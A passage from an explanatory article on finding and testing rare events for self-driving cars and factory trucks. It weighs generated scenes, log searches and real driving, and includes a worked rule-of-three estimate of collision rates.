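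A world model can show an elephant on a road without an artist having to build one, presumably because it was trained on other videos that included elephants. But Waymo's cars have probably recorded few elephants with lidar, if any, so the generated lidar points are a guess, and a detector trained on them learns any errors in that guess. Generated movement can also be wrong. A worker may look right in every frame and still get up from the floor in a way no person would. Someone also has to think of a rare case in order to request it. Random variation may produce combinations that nobody planned, but engineers then have to recognise which of them could happen.

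### Do artificial scenes help with real ones?

Pasted objects have the clearest measured benefit. In the comparison by Shoeb and colleagues, they made the anomaly detector RbA clearly better at finding obstacles in real photographs. The pasted objects didn't need to look like the real obstacles in the test, because the network only had to learn that something on the road was neither road nor any other familiar class. Teaching a detector to recognise a kneeling worker is harder, and details of posture and clothing probably matter more there.

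The driving model ReCogDrive learned to brake hard from edited recordings, which is encouraging but less direct evidence. Theodoridis and colleagues edited the test obstacles into recordings too, so the experiment doesn't show how the model would react to a real person in the same place.

*WOD-E2E* allows a comparison with real examples. Human raters score possible paths from 0 to 10, and a model gets a rated path's score if it stays close to that path, or a lower score if it strays, with a minimum of 4. Training on two thousand of the dataset's unusual scenes raised the score of Xu and colleagues' baseline model from 7.14 to 7.22 on an internal test of similar scenes. Adding more cameras raised it by another 0.08. The gain from the added scenes was small, so collecting rare cases does not appear to be a quick fix, even when they are real.

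The same study reports scores for two similar models in Waymo's public ranking. DiffusionLTF, trained partly on scenes from the CARLA simulator, scored 7.717, while UniPlan, trained on recorded driving, scored 7.779. Xu and colleagues suspect that models of this design perform worse when their training data look too different from one another. The two models also differed in other training data, so the small gap between them is weak evidence of how simulated data compare with recorded data.

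The gap was larger in the factory results. U-Net trained on simulated images did much worse on real photographs than anomaly detection trained on a few real ones. The two differed in method as well as data, so a cleaner experiment would be to train the same network once on simulated images and once on real ones, then test both on the same real photographs. For a network trained only in simulation, every real photograph may be a covariate corner case in Schmidt and colleagues' sense, because the whole image looks different from the training set.

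The most important evidence for world models would be a lower failure rate on real rare events that the model had no part in choosing. The recalls are a reason for caution. Waymo's cars drove into floodwater and freeway work zones in the months after the company introduced its World Model, even though the tool can generate almost any scene. Waymo may not have simulated those situations, or the simulated cars may have handled them well.

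### From simulated tests to a real rate

Simulation can help to prove that a rate is low, but only in combination with real data. For a known case,

collision rate = how often the case occurs × chance of a collision when it does.

Take the worker who steps out from behind a pallet stack at the worst moment once in 100,000 passes. If 10,000 simulated trucks all stop in time, the rule of three puts the chance of a collision in such a case below 3 in 10,000. The rate is then below

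1/100,000 × 3/10,000 = 3 in a billion passes.

To show this by ordinary driving, the trucks would need a billion passes without a collision.

The calculation is reliable only if the frequency comes from real observation and the simulated truck fails as often as a real one. Engineers can check the failure rate by testing a real truck with a dummy on a rail. If the truck stops in all of 300 trials, the rule of three puts the chance of a collision below 1 percent in each encounter. Multiplying by the frequency gives a collision rate below one in 10 million passes. This limit is much weaker than the simulated result, but it depends on far fewer assumptions. Ordinary driving would take 30 million passes without a collision to show the same.

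Neither calculation includes a worker who steps out from somewhere the engineers didn't consider. A total for the whole plant would have to add up every case, including the ones missing from the list. Of the three methods, only driving includes those automatically.

| | Events nobody imagined | Events too dangerous to stage | Proof that a rate is low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving more | Reveals them as often as they happen | Reveals them only when someone is at risk | Possible for large fleets, if the system and its surroundings stay much the same |
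| Searching logs | Reveals them if a sensor recorded them and a rule or person notices | Finds past crashes and near misses | Shows how often known cases occur, but misses some |
| Simulation | Seldom reveals them, since people choose what to simulate | Produces as many as needed | Possible for known cases, with real frequencies and real checks |

The methods are most useful in sequence. Driving reveals a case, a search shows how common it is, simulation produces variations of it, and a staged test checks the simulation. Waymo has the fleet and the tools to do all of this. A single plant has to start with its logs, because its vehicles drive too little for it to wait for accidents.

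Those logs can be more useful than a camera recording. If the trucks at the Washington bottling plant stored their alarms and emergency stops, someone could have listed every time an alarm ended and the truck restarted without an emergency stop. That search doesn't depend on a detector, so it can't miss a man because he is kneeling. It would have returned some harmless stops for passers-by, but also the occasions when a worker had pulled plastic from under the forks without being hurt.
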